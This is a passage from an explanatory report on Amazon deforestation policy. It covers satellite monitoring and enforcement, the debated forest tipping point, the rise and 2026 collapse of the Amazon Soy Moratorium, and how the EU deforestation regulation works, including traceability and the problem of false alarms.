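Average annual clearing rose 60%, from about 7,100 km² in 2015–2018 to 11,400 km² in 2019–2022. DETER's sensors were better in the later period than in 2012, when clearing was less than half as high. The government therefore had the information it needed to act, and much of the failure was in how it used the alerts.

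Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in January 2023, revived the action plan and ended the system of hearings. The environment ministry reported that Ibama's fines for offences against Amazon vegetation in 2023 were about double the average of the previous four years. Clearing in 2026 was the lowest since measurements began in 1988 and 71.2% below the 2022 level, according to Superinteressante's *Desmatamento na Amazônia e no Cerrado cai para o menor nível* (2026).

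Other things changed besides enforcement. High beef and soy prices and a weak currency made new farmland more attractive in 2020 and 2021. The years in the table also don't line up with changes of government, since Bolsonaro was president for five of the months counted in the 2023 total. But together with the cloud study, the rise and fall in deforestation are good evidence that satellites protect forest only when someone is prepared to punish offenders.

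Other monitors confirm the recent decline but disagree about its size. MapBiomas' *RAD 2025* (2026), from a Brazilian mapping network, shows that clearing in the Amazon fell by 77% between the calendar years 2022 and 2025. Último Segundo's *Imazon* (2026) reports that Imazon, a research institute, recorded a fall of 23% in the latest year, whereas INPE recorded 41.8%. Censipam's *BDI Nº 11* (2026), from another federal agency, reports 10% more clearing in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier, but it also counts regrown forest, and its published subtotals don't add up.

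The official figure is a proxy that leaves out most of the damage from fire and logging. PRODES counts forest only once the canopy has completely gone, so it misses degraded forest, which has lost some of its trees. Imazon found 35,229 km² of newly degraded forest in the year to July 2025, ten times the area it recorded as cleared. The newly degraded area fell to 2,577 km² the next year. A government that aimed only to lower the official annual figure could succeed while fires thinned out the remaining forest. IPAM's *Decline in deforestation alerts highlights the impact of public policies* (2026) gives a similar warning and also lists illegal mining and climate change as continuing threats.

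Lula has promised to end deforestation by 2030, but Congress may work against that goal. TNOnline's *Desmatamento na Amazônia registra maior recuo da década* (2026) describes bills that would loosen the limits on clearing and a Senate vote to allow ranching and mining in part of a national forest in Pará.

### Regrowth and the proposed threshold

Forest can return to abandoned land, and Assunção and colleagues put regrowth at 23% of the cleared area. Lourens Poorter and colleagues estimated in 2021 that when a tropical forest regrows, the soil largely recovers within ten years, but the forest's biomass and mix of species take more than 120 years. Losing old-growth forest is therefore irreversible within a human lifetime, even if people leave the land alone. Some scientists fear a much larger loss, in which the remaining forest dries out until it can't sustain itself.

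The fear is based on how the forest recycles rain. Wind carries moisture from the Atlantic across the basin, and when it falls as rain, the trees draw up much of the water and release it into the air, where it can fall again further downwind. In the 1970s the Brazilian scientist Eneas Salati and his colleagues estimated that the Amazon produces about half its own rain this way. Later estimates are mostly between a quarter and a third. Pasture returns less water to the air than forest, so clearing in the east can reduce rain hundreds of kilometres downwind.

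In a simple invented example, air carrying 100 units of moisture crosses five zones. In each zone, 40% of the moisture falls as rain. Forest returns 75% of that rain to the air, and pasture returns 50%. A forested zone therefore passes on 90% of the moisture it receives, and a zone of pasture passes on 80%. If all five zones are forested, the rain in the last one is

0.4 × 100 × 0.9⁴ = 26.2

Suppose the forest in the last zone needs 24 units to survive. If people clear half of the first zone, that forest still gets 24.8 units. If they clear the other half too, it gets 23.3 and dies, although nobody has cut down a tree in the last zone.

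Fire could make such a change permanent. Grass that spreads into a drying forest burns easily, and repeated fires kill the young trees that would have replaced the old ones. Paulo Brando and colleagues burned plots of forest in Mato Grosso and found that fires during the 2007 drought killed far more trees than fires in ordinary years. Grass also spread into the edges of the plots.

The best-known estimate of the threshold comes from a 2018 editorial by Thomas Lovejoy and Carlos Nobre. *Amazon Tipping Point* notes that earlier models had put it at about 40% of the forest if clearing were the only pressure. Allowing for climate change and fire, Lovejoy and Nobre judged that the eastern, southern and central Amazon could become non-forest once people had cleared 20% to 25%. The editorial doesn't show how they calculated this range, so it is better to treat it as expert judgement than as a measurement.

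In a much more thorough assessment, published in *Nature* in 2024, Bernardo Flores and colleagues reviewed the evidence on warming, clearing and three aspects of rainfall, and proposed a limit for each. For clearing, they put the danger point at 20% and a safe limit at 10%, which people have already passed. They estimated that by 2050, between 10% and 47% of the Amazon's forests will face combinations of pressures that could trigger a sudden change. This is an estimate of how much forest will be exposed to the risk, though news reports sometimes present it as a forecast that nearly half the forest will collapse. Flores and colleagues also thought many areas might become degraded forest instead of savanna.

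Climate models give limited support to the idea of a single, large-scale collapse. Isobel Parry, Paul Ritchie and Peter Cox examined seven models in 2022 and found abrupt local losses of forest in five. Across the Amazon, the models typically showed forest carbon increasing, because extra carbon dioxide helps plants grow. But the experiment raised carbon dioxide without simulating future clearing, so it left out much of the pressure that worries Lovejoy and Nobre.

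More recent observational work suggests that the damage starts early. Marco Franco and colleagues reported in 2025 that clearing accounted for about three-quarters of the fall in dry-season rainfall in the Brazilian Amazon over 35 years. The sharpest changes came with the first 10% to 40% of forest loss in an area, which makes it unlikely that clearing is safe up to some threshold.

Other scientists doubt that a single threshold exists. The basin's wet north-west could remain forest under conditions that would destroy the forest on its dry southern edge. In a 2025 review, Brando and colleagues questioned the evidence for one basin-wide tipping point and gave more weight to gradual loss from clearing, fire and drought. Gradual loss seems more likely, though large areas of the south and east could still lose their forest if they cross local thresholds.

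If the threshold were real and stood at 20%, monitoring could greatly delay reaching it. By a common estimate, people have cleared about 17% of the basin's original forest, which covered roughly 6 million km². That leaves 180,000 km² before the threshold. Brazil alone would clear that in about 16 years at its 2022 rate, or 54 years at its 2026 rate. Clearing in the other eight countries would shorten both periods, and further warming could lower the threshold.

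## The Amazon Soy Moratorium, 2006 to 2026

Companies as well as public agencies have used Brazil's maps of forest clearing. From 2006, the companies that bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy refused to buy any from newly cleared land. They kept this agreement, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, for almost twenty years. Most of them left at the start of 2026, when Brazil's biggest soy-growing state withdrew tax benefits from the agreement's members.

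People decided what to clear, plant and buy, while software compared maps. The traders' target was profit from soy, which left out the forest.

### How the pact worked

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to large-scale deforestation. At the time, almost a third of new soy fields in the Amazon directly replaced forest. The campaign threatened the traders' reputations and sales, and by July their two trade associations had announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. The ban came less than three months after the report, although PRODES had been mapping the clearing since 1988.

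The traders kept renewing the ban, and in 2016 they extended it indefinitely. They also moved the cutoff from July 2006 to 22 July 2008 to match the Forest Code, the law that limits clearing on private land.

A working group of traders, environmental organisations and government agencies ran the monitoring. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, and the Associated Press describe a yearly routine:

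1. Analysts used satellite images to map soy fields, mostly in municipalities with more than 5,000 hectares of the crop.
2. They laid this map over the PRODES record of clearing since July 2008.
3. Where soy and cleared land overlapped, they found the farm in the Rural Environmental Registry, which records property boundaries, and sometimes visited it.
4. The working group put farms that had broken the rule on a list.
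5. Traders checked the list and stopped buying from those farms.
6. Independent auditors reviewed each trader's suppliers once a year.

The analysts checked cleared patches larger than 25 hectares. Rausch reports in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium* that the monitored area contained 98% of the region's soy in the 2018/19 season. Few farmers broke the rule. By the time of the 2020 study, the working group had found 64,316 hectares of soy in violation, about 1.4% of the Amazon's crop.

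The rule could also discourage ranchers who had never planted soy from clearing forest. Suppose, using invented figures, that clearing a hectare costs 1,000 reais and the resulting pasture is worth 800, but there is a 20% chance that a soy farmer will later buy the land for 3,000. The cleared hectare is then worth an average of 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 3,000 = 1,240 reais, so clearing it is profitable. If no large trader will ever buy soy from that hectare, it is worth only 800 and clearing it loses money.

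### How much forest it saved

The government was tightening its own enforcement when the moratorium began, so a fall in clearing doesn't by itself show what the traders achieved. The most widely quoted figure comes from Imaflora, a Brazilian conservation and farming group, which reports that clearing in the monitored municipalities fell by 69% between 2009 and 2022. That figure includes the effects of fines, credit rules and crop prices. Clearing across the whole Brazilian Amazon was higher in 2022 than in 2009, so the monitored municipalities did unusually well, but some of the clearing may have moved to areas without soy.

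Another common figure is the share of new soy planted on freshly cleared forest, which fell from 30% to about 1%, according to Mongabay's *Brazil's soy moratorium dramatically reduced Amazon deforestation* (2015). The drop shows that farmers obeyed the rule, but they could have done so by planting soy on old pasture while ranchers cleared new forest for cattle.

Heilmayr and colleagues isolated the pact's effect by using its limited scope. It covered only soy grown in the Amazon biome, the region of natural rainforest. Farmers also grow soy in the neighbouring Cerrado, a wooded savannah. The study followed about 279,000 forested points between 2002 and 2016 and compared clearing before and after 2006, in the Amazon and the Cerrado, and on land that did and didn't suit soy.

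In the Amazon, the yearly rate of clearing fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land that suited soy than on land that didn't. Some of that difference could have come from lower soy prices or anything else that affected soy farmers in both regions. In the Cerrado, where the pact didn't apply, the rate also fell by 0.42 points more on land that suited soy. Subtracting the second figure from the first leaves

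0.98 − 0.42 = 0.56 points

The full model, which makes all the comparisons together and adjusts for other differences between places, gives an estimated effect of 0.66 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.98). That means 35% less clearing on soy-suitable land than without the pact, or 18,000 km² of forest saved in ten years, though the interval for the area is wide, from 9,000 to 27,000 km². The pact accounts for about a quarter of the decline in clearing on this land.

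This is good evidence that the pact worked. Before 2006, clearing had followed similar trends in the two regions, as the method requires. The effect also appeared where the traders could enforce their rule. Clearing fell by 1.53 points on soy-suitable land that was both in the monitored area and in the property registry, while the pact had no measurable effect on such land that was in neither. Registration without the threat of losing buyers did nothing. Farmers who already planned to obey may have been more likely to register, which would exaggerate this contrast, but the contrast fits the evidence that satellite alerts protect forest only when someone acts on them.

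### What its end might cost

*Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) cites a study published in July 2026 for the 35% reduction. That study, *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026), takes the figure from the 2020 paper, with which it shares two authors, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure.

Its new result is a projection that ending the pact will cause 1.4 million hectares of extra clearing over the next decade, give or take 0.67 million. The 1.4 million figure is the middle of that range, but Sá Pessoa reported it as "up to" 1.4 million and Ahmed (2026), in *Collapse of Amazon soy pact to unleash new deforestation*, as "at least" that much.

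The submitted manuscript, *The Rise and Fall of Brazil's Soy Moratorium*, shows how the researchers calculated the extra clearing by 2035 without the pact. About 23.6 million hectares of soy-suitable forest and other natural vegetation remained in the study area, and people had recently been clearing 0.64% of it a year. At that rate, they would clear 1.6 million hectares by 2035. Adding the 0.66 percentage points a year that the pact was thought to prevent roughly doubles the rate and brings the total to 3.0 million hectares, an increase of 1.4 million.

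The result depends heavily on the assumption that the pact still prevented 0.66 percentage points of clearing a year. Before the pact began, people were clearing 3.2% of this forest a year, so there was much more clearing to prevent then. If the pact instead prevented a constant 35% of clearing, the rate without it would be 0.98%, and the same method would give about 0.75 million hectares (7,500 km²) of extra loss. That is still more than Brazil cleared in the entire Amazon in 2025.

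Two of the paper's six authors work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which belonged to the pact's working group and defended it in court. WWF-Switzerland helped fund the research. The data and code are public, so critics can check the calculation.

### Where the clearing might have gone

Leakage is harm that moves to a place, product or supplier that a rule doesn't cover. The moratorium left many opportunities for leakage because it covered only one crop in one biome, and the Forest Code lets landowners clear far more of their land in the Cerrado than in the Amazon.

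Soy farmers could expand without clearing more forest. Soy production in the Amazon rose from 4.9 million tonnes in 2006 to 17.2 million in 2019, according to the UCSB Bren School. Between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of suitable land had been deforested before the cutoff, and farmers planted much of the new soy on old pasture. But a rancher who sells his pasture to a soy farmer can use the money to clear forest elsewhere, and a map of soy fields would not show the connection.

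Heilmayr and colleagues looked for several kinds of leakage. If the pact had pushed soy farmers across the boundary, clearing should have risen in the nearest parts of the Cerrado compared with more distant parts, but it didn't. They also found no significant increase in clearing for other uses, or in clearing in parts of the Amazon that the working group didn't monitor. They could not rule out leakage over longer distances. Any leakage into the parts of the Cerrado they used for comparison would have made the pact look more effective than it was.

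In 2022 Nelson Villoria and three co-authors used a model of the soy market to estimate leakage over these longer distances. They found that 43% to 50% of the clearing that soy companies' policies prevented moved elsewhere in Brazil. If the same share of the 18,000 km² moved, the net saving would be about 9,000 to 10,000 km². The model relies on assumptions about how farmers respond to prices, but it can include effects that a comparison between neighbouring areas would miss. The pact probably still saved a lot of forest, though perhaps only half as much as the usual figure suggests.

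The traders' rule rejected soy grown on cleared land, but it didn't stop soy farmers from clearing forest for cattle. Rausch and colleagues identified 4,783 soy farms, nearly a quarter of those in the Amazon, that had cleared forest since July 2008 and had less forest than the law normally requires. Much of that clearing was probably illegal, yet most of these farms could still sell to the traders because they hadn't planted soy on the cleared land. *Reviver a Moratória da Soja*, a letter to *Science* by de Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026), argued that Brazil should close the pact's loopholes instead of ending it.

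### The farmers' case

The traders refused soy even from the 20% of a property that Amazon landowners can generally clear legally. A farmer who legally cleared a field in 2010 therefore lost almost every large buyer for soy grown there, even though those buyers still accepted soy from a neighbour who had cleared far more land in 2005.

Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, argued that this hurt small and medium producers most, as Tribuna do Paraná's *STF julga leis que restringem incentivos a empresas da moratória da soja* reports. Dias Toffoli, a Supreme Court justice, agreed, and added that the rule doesn't protect the environment because the owner can grow something else on the same land. That is true of land that is already cleared, but it overlooks people who decide not to clear forest because they know they couldn't sell soy grown there.

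At a Supreme Court hearing in March 2026, Aprosoja's lawyer said that about 95% of clearing in the monitored region was unrelated to soy, according to Repórter Brasil's *Estudo opõe ruralistas e ambientalistas no STF* (2026). This is weak evidence against the pact, because if a ban on soy from cleared land works, soy should account for very little of the clearing that remains.

A lawyer for the national farming confederation told the same hearing that the pact was a "classic cartel". This objection is harder to dismiss, because when buyers with 90% of a market agree on what they will accept, sellers have almost nowhere else to go. But the pact needed that market share to work. If one trader had refused the soy alone, a rival would have bought it. RealPage's customers allegedly used similar collective power to raise rents. A court that asks only whether competitors acted together would have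 to treat the two cases alike, even though the soy pact protected forest.

A buyers' cartel normally tries to pay its suppliers less. Rausch and colleagues compared average soy prices on either side of the Amazon's boundary and found no systematic difference, so they concluded that the traders had not fixed prices. They were more cautious in an earlier manuscript, where they pointed out that a municipal average could hide lower prices for blocked farmers and higher prices for everyone else. Also, the farmers' main complaint was about a boycott, which a price comparison can't disprove.

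The disputed area was fairly small. Landowners had legally cleared about 739,000 hectares of soy-suitable land since the cutoff, and fewer than 20,000 of those hectares were on farms that grew soy. Soy farmers could have planted another 1.7 million hectares of their own land without violating the moratorium. Rausch and colleagues infer that some of the opposition came from people who hoped to profit from clearing new land. That is plausible, but it doesn't address the complaint of a farmer who obeyed the law and still couldn't sell his crop to the main buyers.

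### How the pact came apart

On 24 October 2024 the governor of Mato Grosso, the largest soy-growing state, signed a law denying tax benefits and public land to companies that join agreements, such as the moratorium, that restrict farming more than Brazilian law does. Several political parties challenged it in the Supreme Court. Justice Flávio Dino suspended the law that December, then decided in April 2025 that its main article could take effect on 1 January 2026 (Fachin, 2025, *ADI 7774*).

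In August 2025, investigators at Brazil's competition authority, CADE, opened a case against two trade associations and about 30 companies, and ordered them to suspend the moratorium or pay 250,000 reais a day. A federal court blocked the order within days, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), an account by the Brazilian law firm Lefosse Advogados. In November, Dino halted every case about the moratorium nationwide until the Supreme Court could rule.

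No authority had managed to ban the moratorium by the end of 2025, but on 1 January 2026 the companies in it lost their tax benefits in Mato Grosso. Four days later Abiove, which represents most of the big traders, announced that it was starting to withdraw (Bloomberg, 2026). By July the moratorium's website no longer listed any signatory companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

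Published figures for the tax benefits conflict. Lucas Beber, president of Mato Grosso's soy growers' association, told the Associated Press that companies in the pact received about 4 billion reais ($744 million) a year, citing state estimates. Veja's *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória* reports a preliminary count by the state's audit court of at least 4.7 billion reais in total from 2019 to 2024, or about 780 million a year. Grist estimates $840 million for the same six years, which roughly matches the court's count. The court's figure seems more reliable because it is broken down by company, with 1.56 billion reais for Bunge and 1.31 billion for ADM. Beber's annual figure is about five times as high, and his association wanted the pact to end.

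A trader could calculate the tax benefits it would lose by staying, but the cost of leaving depended on how its customers would react. European buyers had been the main reason for the pact, and according to Beber they now take less than 14% of Brazil's soy exports.

The sum was small compared with the damage, but nobody was paying the traders to keep carbon in the forest. If 780 million reais a year would have kept the pact going, and the pact would have prevented the 745 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions that Rausch and colleagues project from extra clearing over a decade, the cost would have been about $2 a tonne. If the extra clearing is only half as large, the cost would have been closer to $4 a tonne.

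Pressure from buyers had worked well for nearly two decades. It changed the traders' behaviour within three months, and the pact survived Bolsonaro's presidency, when government fines lost most of their force. But it protected the forest by making deforestation unprofitable for the traders, so the state could undo it by making it more expensive to stay in the pact than to leave. The satellites and the list of blocked farms were still working. WWF Brazil blamed the companies, saying the law had not abolished the pact and that they had chosen tax incentives over the forest.

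### The Supreme Court's ruling

The Supreme Court began hearing the cases in March 2026, then suspended them to let the two sides negotiate. Datagro reports that they had 90 days but did not reach an agreement. On 12 August the court upheld both the state laws and the pact.

According to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*, Dino reasoned that a state may attach conditions to its tax benefits, and that companies that give up those benefits remain free to buy more selectively. Edson Fachin, the court's president, cast the only vote against the state laws. He said a state can't use taxes to penalise companies for protecting the environment more than the law requires.

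The vote on the pact's legality was closer. Folha de Pernambuco's *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* lists six justices who found the pact lawful and three who wanted to leave the question to CADE. Toffoli, one of the three, said he considered the pact a cartel. The majority also ordered the closure of all cases accusing the traders of acting illegally. CADE dismissed its case in September without deciding whether the pact had harmed competition. On 7 October it rejected an appeal from Mato Grosso's soy growers and fined them 250,000 reais for trying to delay the outcome.

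The moratorium is therefore legal, but a company that rejoined it would lose its tax benefits in Mato Grosso. Abiove welcomed the ruling and referred to the moratorium in the past tense.

### After the traders left

Clearing fell to 1,295 km² in the first half of 2026, 38% less than a year earlier, according to Mongabay's *Amazon deforestation falls to 10-year low in first half of 2026* (2026). Six months is too short to judge the effect, because people need time to buy forest, clear it and prepare the soil for soy. Federal enforcement was also strong. André Lima, the environment ministry's secretary for deforestation control, expects legal clearing to increase, but he told the Associated Press that total clearing could keep falling, though more slowly, if enforcement continues. A future government might not continue it, and the pact would no longer limit the damage.

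The traders say they will now each meet their customers' environmental demands on their own. Cargill, for example, has promised to remove deforestation from its supply chains by 2030. Separate policies are easier to evade than a joint one, because a farmer can sell soy from old fields to a strict buyer and soy from new fields to a lax one.

The environment ministry could make this harder by publishing a list of properties with no clearing since 2008, which a 2023 decree allows. Any company could consult the list without making an agreement with its rivals, which would avoid much of the cartel problem. Federal prosecutors run another scheme, the Green Grains Protocol, but so far only in the state of Pará. It targets illegal clearing, so it wouldn't replace the moratorium's protection for the 9.1 million hectares of soy-suitable forest that landowners can still clear legally.

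Foreign governments may also pressure Brazil. In June 2026 the United States trade office cited Mato Grosso's law when it justified a 25% tariff on Brazil, arguing that the law had given Brazilian producers an unfair advantage by penalising the traders' pact. Some people want to revive the moratorium with a 2020 cutoff, to match the European Union's import rules. Rausch and colleagues object that this would forgive twelve years of clearing and could lead landowners to expect Brazil to forgive future clearing too.

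## The European Union's deforestation regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2024), usually called the EUDR, prohibits companies from selling cattle products, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy or wood in the EU if they came from land deforested after 31 December 2020. It applies to larger companies from 30 December 2026. It also covers exports from the EU and listed products made from these commodities, such as chocolate and tyres.

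A buyer who wants the cheapest coffee of a given quality has no commercial reason to ask whether the farm used to be forest. The law rules out some options, as the legal floors do in the four-attribute example, rather than putting a price on the forest. It leaves buyers, or their software, to find the cheapest of the rest, so a purchasing program can obey it without any representation of what a forest is worth.

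This requires traceability, the ability to follow a product back to the plot of land or the animal it came from. It also requires a definition of forest, which in the law is more than half a hectare of land with trees over 5 metres tall and a canopy covering more than 10% of the ground. The law defines deforestation as converting forest to farmland, so clearing it for a mine doesn't count. Much of Brazil's Cerrado has too few tall trees to count as forest.

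### A shipment of coffee

Suppose an importer in Hamburg buys a container of about 19 tonnes of coffee from a cooperative in Honduras. Fifty farmers each supply 380 kg.

1. The cooperative records where each farmer's coffee grew. One point of latitude and longitude is enough for a plot of up to four hectares, but a larger plot needs an outline. The coordinates must have six decimal places, which is a precision of about 11 centimetres and much finer than a phone can measure.
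2. The cooperative keeps this coffee apart from coffee of unknown origin, and sends the coordinates and harvest dates to the importer.
3. The importer checks the plots for clearing since 2020. It also collects evidence that the farmers obeyed Honduran law, including laws on land rights, labour and tax.
4. The importer assesses the risk that something is wrong, taking account of corruption, forged documents and mixing along the way. If the risk is more than negligible, it has to get more evidence or leave the coffee out.
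5. The importer files a due diligence statement in an EU database, which makes it legally responsible for the shipment. Customs officers need the statement's reference number before they release the coffee.
6. The importer passes the number to the roaster that buys the coffee. Companies further along only record whom they bought from and which businesses they sold to.

The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) reports that Honduras has already shipped fully traceable coffee to the EU, including coffee from smallholders. Ethiopia has a similar system that uses mobile apps to record farm locations.

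The Commission sorts countries into three levels of risk. On its May 2025 list, only Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Myanmar are high-risk. Honduras and Brazil are standard-risk, and most other countries, including every EU member, are low-risk. An importer who buys only from low-risk countries can normally skip the fourth step. Each member state must check at least 1% of the companies that buy from low-risk countries every year, 3% of those that buy from standard-risk countries and 9% of those that buy from high-risk ones.

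The maximum fine must be at least 4% of a company's annual turnover in the EU, and authorities can also confiscate the goods and the revenue from them. For an importer with an EU turnover of €50 million, 4% is €2 million. If inspectors chose companies at random, checked 3% of them each year and caught every cheat they checked, the expected fine would be €60,000 a year. Inspectors are supposed to choose by risk, so a suspicious company should be more likely to be checked, though a careless one might still accept the risk.

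### False alarms

An importer with thousands of suppliers can't look at every plot, so software does the first check. It places each plot on a map of forest cover in 2020. A plot that was already farmland passes. The software flags a plot if the map shows forest where coffee now grows, or if later satellite images show that trees have disappeared.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has built a free world map for this purpose, with pixels 10 metres wide. A four-hectare plot covers 400 pixels, but a farmer who gives a single point identifies only one. The software then has no boundary for the plot, so it may miss a cleared corner or flag a neighbour's trees.

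Coffee is particularly hard to check because it often grows under tall shade trees, so the farm looks like forest from above. The regulation does not count crops under tree cover as forest. But if the map marks a 40-year-old shade farm as forest, the software will treat the farm as forest that the farmer has cleared since 2020.

Bourgoin and colleagues, who made the map, tested it against thousands of sample points and found it correct at about nine in ten. It was more likely to show forest where there was none than to miss real forest. That accuracy is good for a global map, but a 10% error rate causes serious problems when few farmers have done anything wrong.

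This invented example has 10,000 plots, and the software catches 90% of those that people really deforested:

| Plots really deforested | Innocent plots flagged by mistake | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 90 | 990 | 92% |
| 1% | 2% | 90 | 198 | 69% |
| 20% | 10% | 1,800 | 800 | 31% |

In the first row, only 100 of the 10,000 plots were deforested, so a small error rate on the other 9,900 produces far more flags than a high detection rate on the 100. The second row shows that even a much better map would mostly flag innocent farmers. The third row has the same error rates as the first, but most of its flags are correct because deforestation is common there. An importer therefore can't tell from the map's accuracy alone whether a flag is likely to be correct.

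The Commission offers the map as an aid to assessing risk, so a flag is supposed to prompt an investigation. Sharper images, old photographs or a visit to the farm can clear a wrongly flagged farmer, but whether anyone investigates depends on what it costs. The Joint Research Centre also updates the map when users report mistakes.

### Why a buyer might drop small farmers

If each of the 50 farms in the container has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance that none is flagged is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A single estate that filled the container would have a 90% chance of passing. Errors on neighbouring farms tend to occur together, so the real difference is smaller, but the importer still has a strong reason to prefer the estate.

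Suppose also that a visit to a flagged farm costs €60 and the importer earns 10 cents on each kilo. The importer earns only €38 on the farmer's 380 kg, so dropping the farmer is cheaper than checking whether the flag is right. This can happen without any hostility towards smallholders, because the importer is minimising cost and legal risk, and neither includes the farmer's income. A law that corrects for one attribute missing from companies' objectives can therefore give them a new proxy objective that leaves out another.

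The Commission lets companies that trade in bulk declare more plots than supplied a shipment, so they don't have to track whose beans went into which container. However, each extra plot adds another chance of a false alarm.

Some buyers appear to have reacted this way. In December 2023 Reuters reported that European coffee companies were already turning away from small farmers in Africa because of the law. The report relied on people in the trade, and nobody has yet measured how many farmers have lost buyers. Three months earlier, 17 countries, including Brazil and Indonesia, had written to EU leaders complaining that the law took a one-size-fits-all approach and would hurt smallholders.

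The regulation suggests that importers could help small suppliers with training and investment, but doesn't require them to. The EU and its member states fund some of this work. The Honduran shipments show that such support can succeed, though running a pilot with outside help is easier than covering a whole country's harvest. The Commission doesn't have to report on how the law has affected smallholders until June 2030, by which time farmers who lost their buyers in 2027 may have cut down their coffee or sold their land.

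### Cattle that change ranches

Unlike a coffee bush, a Brazilian steer may move between three or more ranches during its life. One breeds calves, another raises them and a third fattens them. The slaughterhouse buys only from the last ranch, its direct supplier, and may know nothing about the earlier ones, its indirect suppliers. EU rules require the importer to have the location of every place where the animal was kept, even temporarily.

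Under the regulation, a single point is enough to give the location of a cattle ranch, even one of 5,000 hectares. Only plots for other commodities need an outline. To find out whether the owner has cleared part of the ranch, an importer would have to look up its boundaries in a property registry.

A bigger problem is that most Brazilian cattle have no individual identification. When cattle move between ranches, a transit permit records only the group and the two ranches. Suppose ranch A, whose owner cleared forest in 2022, sends 100 calves to ranch B, which already has 300 calves from ranches with no recent clearing. B later sends 100 of the 400 to ranch C for fattening. About 25 of those probably came from A, but nobody can tell which. A buyer who knew about A would have to refuse all 100 or accept the risk, and most buyers would never learn about A because the permits are not public.

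Checks on direct suppliers have a fairly good record. Brazil's largest meatpackers agreed in 2009 to stop buying from ranches that cleared forest in the Amazon. Holly Gibbs and colleagues studied ranches in Pará that sold to one of them, JBS, and reported in 2016 that the share with recent clearing had fallen from 36% in 2009 to 4% in 2013. But a rancher JBS rejects can still sell his cattle to a neighbour it accepts. Raoni Rajão and colleagues tried to include such sales in a 2020 study, and estimated that at least 17% of the beef exported to the EU from the Amazon and Cerrado might be linked to illegal deforestation. Their estimate doesn't predict how much beef the new law will exclude, because they counted illegal clearing since 2008, while the EU counts all clearing since the end of 2020.

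Numbered ear tags would solve the problem of ranch B if somebody tagged each calf where it was born and recorded every move. Brazil already tags cattle for the European market, but it designed that system for animal health, and an animal can qualify after as little as 90 days in it. In December 2024 the agriculture ministry announced a plan to build a database, start tagging in 2027, and tag the entire national herd of about 240 million by the end of 2032. Pará had set itself a deadline of the end of 2026, but by late 2025 it had tagged only a small fraction of its cattle.

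For several years, importers will depend on the minority of ranches that can trace an animal from birth. Slaughterhouses could send beef from those ranches to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, a form of leakage. Brazilians eat most of the country's beef and China is the largest foreign buyer, so shipments to Europe could become free of deforestation while ranchers cleared almost as much forest as before.

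### Two postponements

The EU adopted the regulation in May 2023 and has since delayed its main duties twice:

| | Large and medium companies | Most micro and small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original date | 30 December 2024 | 30 June 2025 |
| After the first delay (December 2024) | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| After the second delay (December 2025) | 30 December 2026 | 30 June 2027 |

According to Mondaq's *EU Legislator's Amendment To The EUDR*, the Commission proposed the first delay on 2 October 2024 in response to requests from industries and governments around the world. The main reason for the second delay was the Commission's fear that its own database would fail, after new projections suggested that it would receive far more traffic than planned.

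*Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), which enacted the second delay, also reduced the paperwork. Under the original text, every larger company along the supply chain had to file its own statement and make sure that its suppliers had done their checks. Now only the company that first places the product on the EU market, or exports it, has to do so. This removes much duplication, but also most of the chances for a second company to notice a mistake. Under the Commission's guidance, a roaster doesn't have to ask for a missing reference number and can assume, in good faith, that its supplier didn't need to provide one. Large companies must still investigate if somebody brings them well-founded evidence of a violation.

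Small producers in low-risk countries who sell their own goods in the EU can file a short declaration once and give a postal address instead of coordinates. The Honduran farmers do not qualify because Honduras is standard-risk. USDA staff noted that the simplifications mainly benefit operators in the EU.

### The 2026 review

The same amendment required the Commission to look for further simplifications. The Commission reported on 4 May 2026 and decided against reopening the law. It estimates that the changes so far, together with new guidance, will cut companies' yearly compliance costs by about 75% from the original level.

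Draft changes to the list of products would add instant coffee, frozen cattle tongues and soap made with palm oil, and remove retreaded tyres and leather. If the leather exemption takes effect, importers will have to trace a steer's beef through every ranch but will not have to trace its hide.

Importers had hoped for relief from having to show that producers obeyed local law, which Mondaq's *EU Regulation On Deforestation-free Products (EUDR)* describes as one of the regulation's most complex burdens. The Commission's new guidance lets them start with public reports on the country or region and collect detailed evidence only where those reports indicate a higher risk. Some companies and governments wanted to go further and create a "zero-risk" category of countries with few or no checks. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, warned that traders could hide the origin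 of goods from deforested land by sending them through such a country, according to Flexport's *EUDR update* (2026). The Commission did not propose the category.

Environmental groups were not satisfied either. JURIST's *Rights group calls on European Commission to revise anti-deforestation regulation* (2026) reports that Human Rights Watch urged the Commission to revise the regulation three days after the review came out.

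A third delay now looks very unlikely. Condon's *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (2026) described a September webinar that seemed to remove any doubt among Australian exporters. At the end of October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave 30 December as the start date.

Some governments are not ready to enforce the law. Miljö & Utveckling's *11 nyheter på EU:s hållbarhetsagenda* reports that the Commission has opened proceedings against Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland because they haven't appointed enforcement authorities or haven't notified it of them. The deadline was December 2023. The electronic link between national customs systems and the EU database isn't due until December 2029, so until then many importers will have to give customs officers their reference numbers separately.

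### What the law might save

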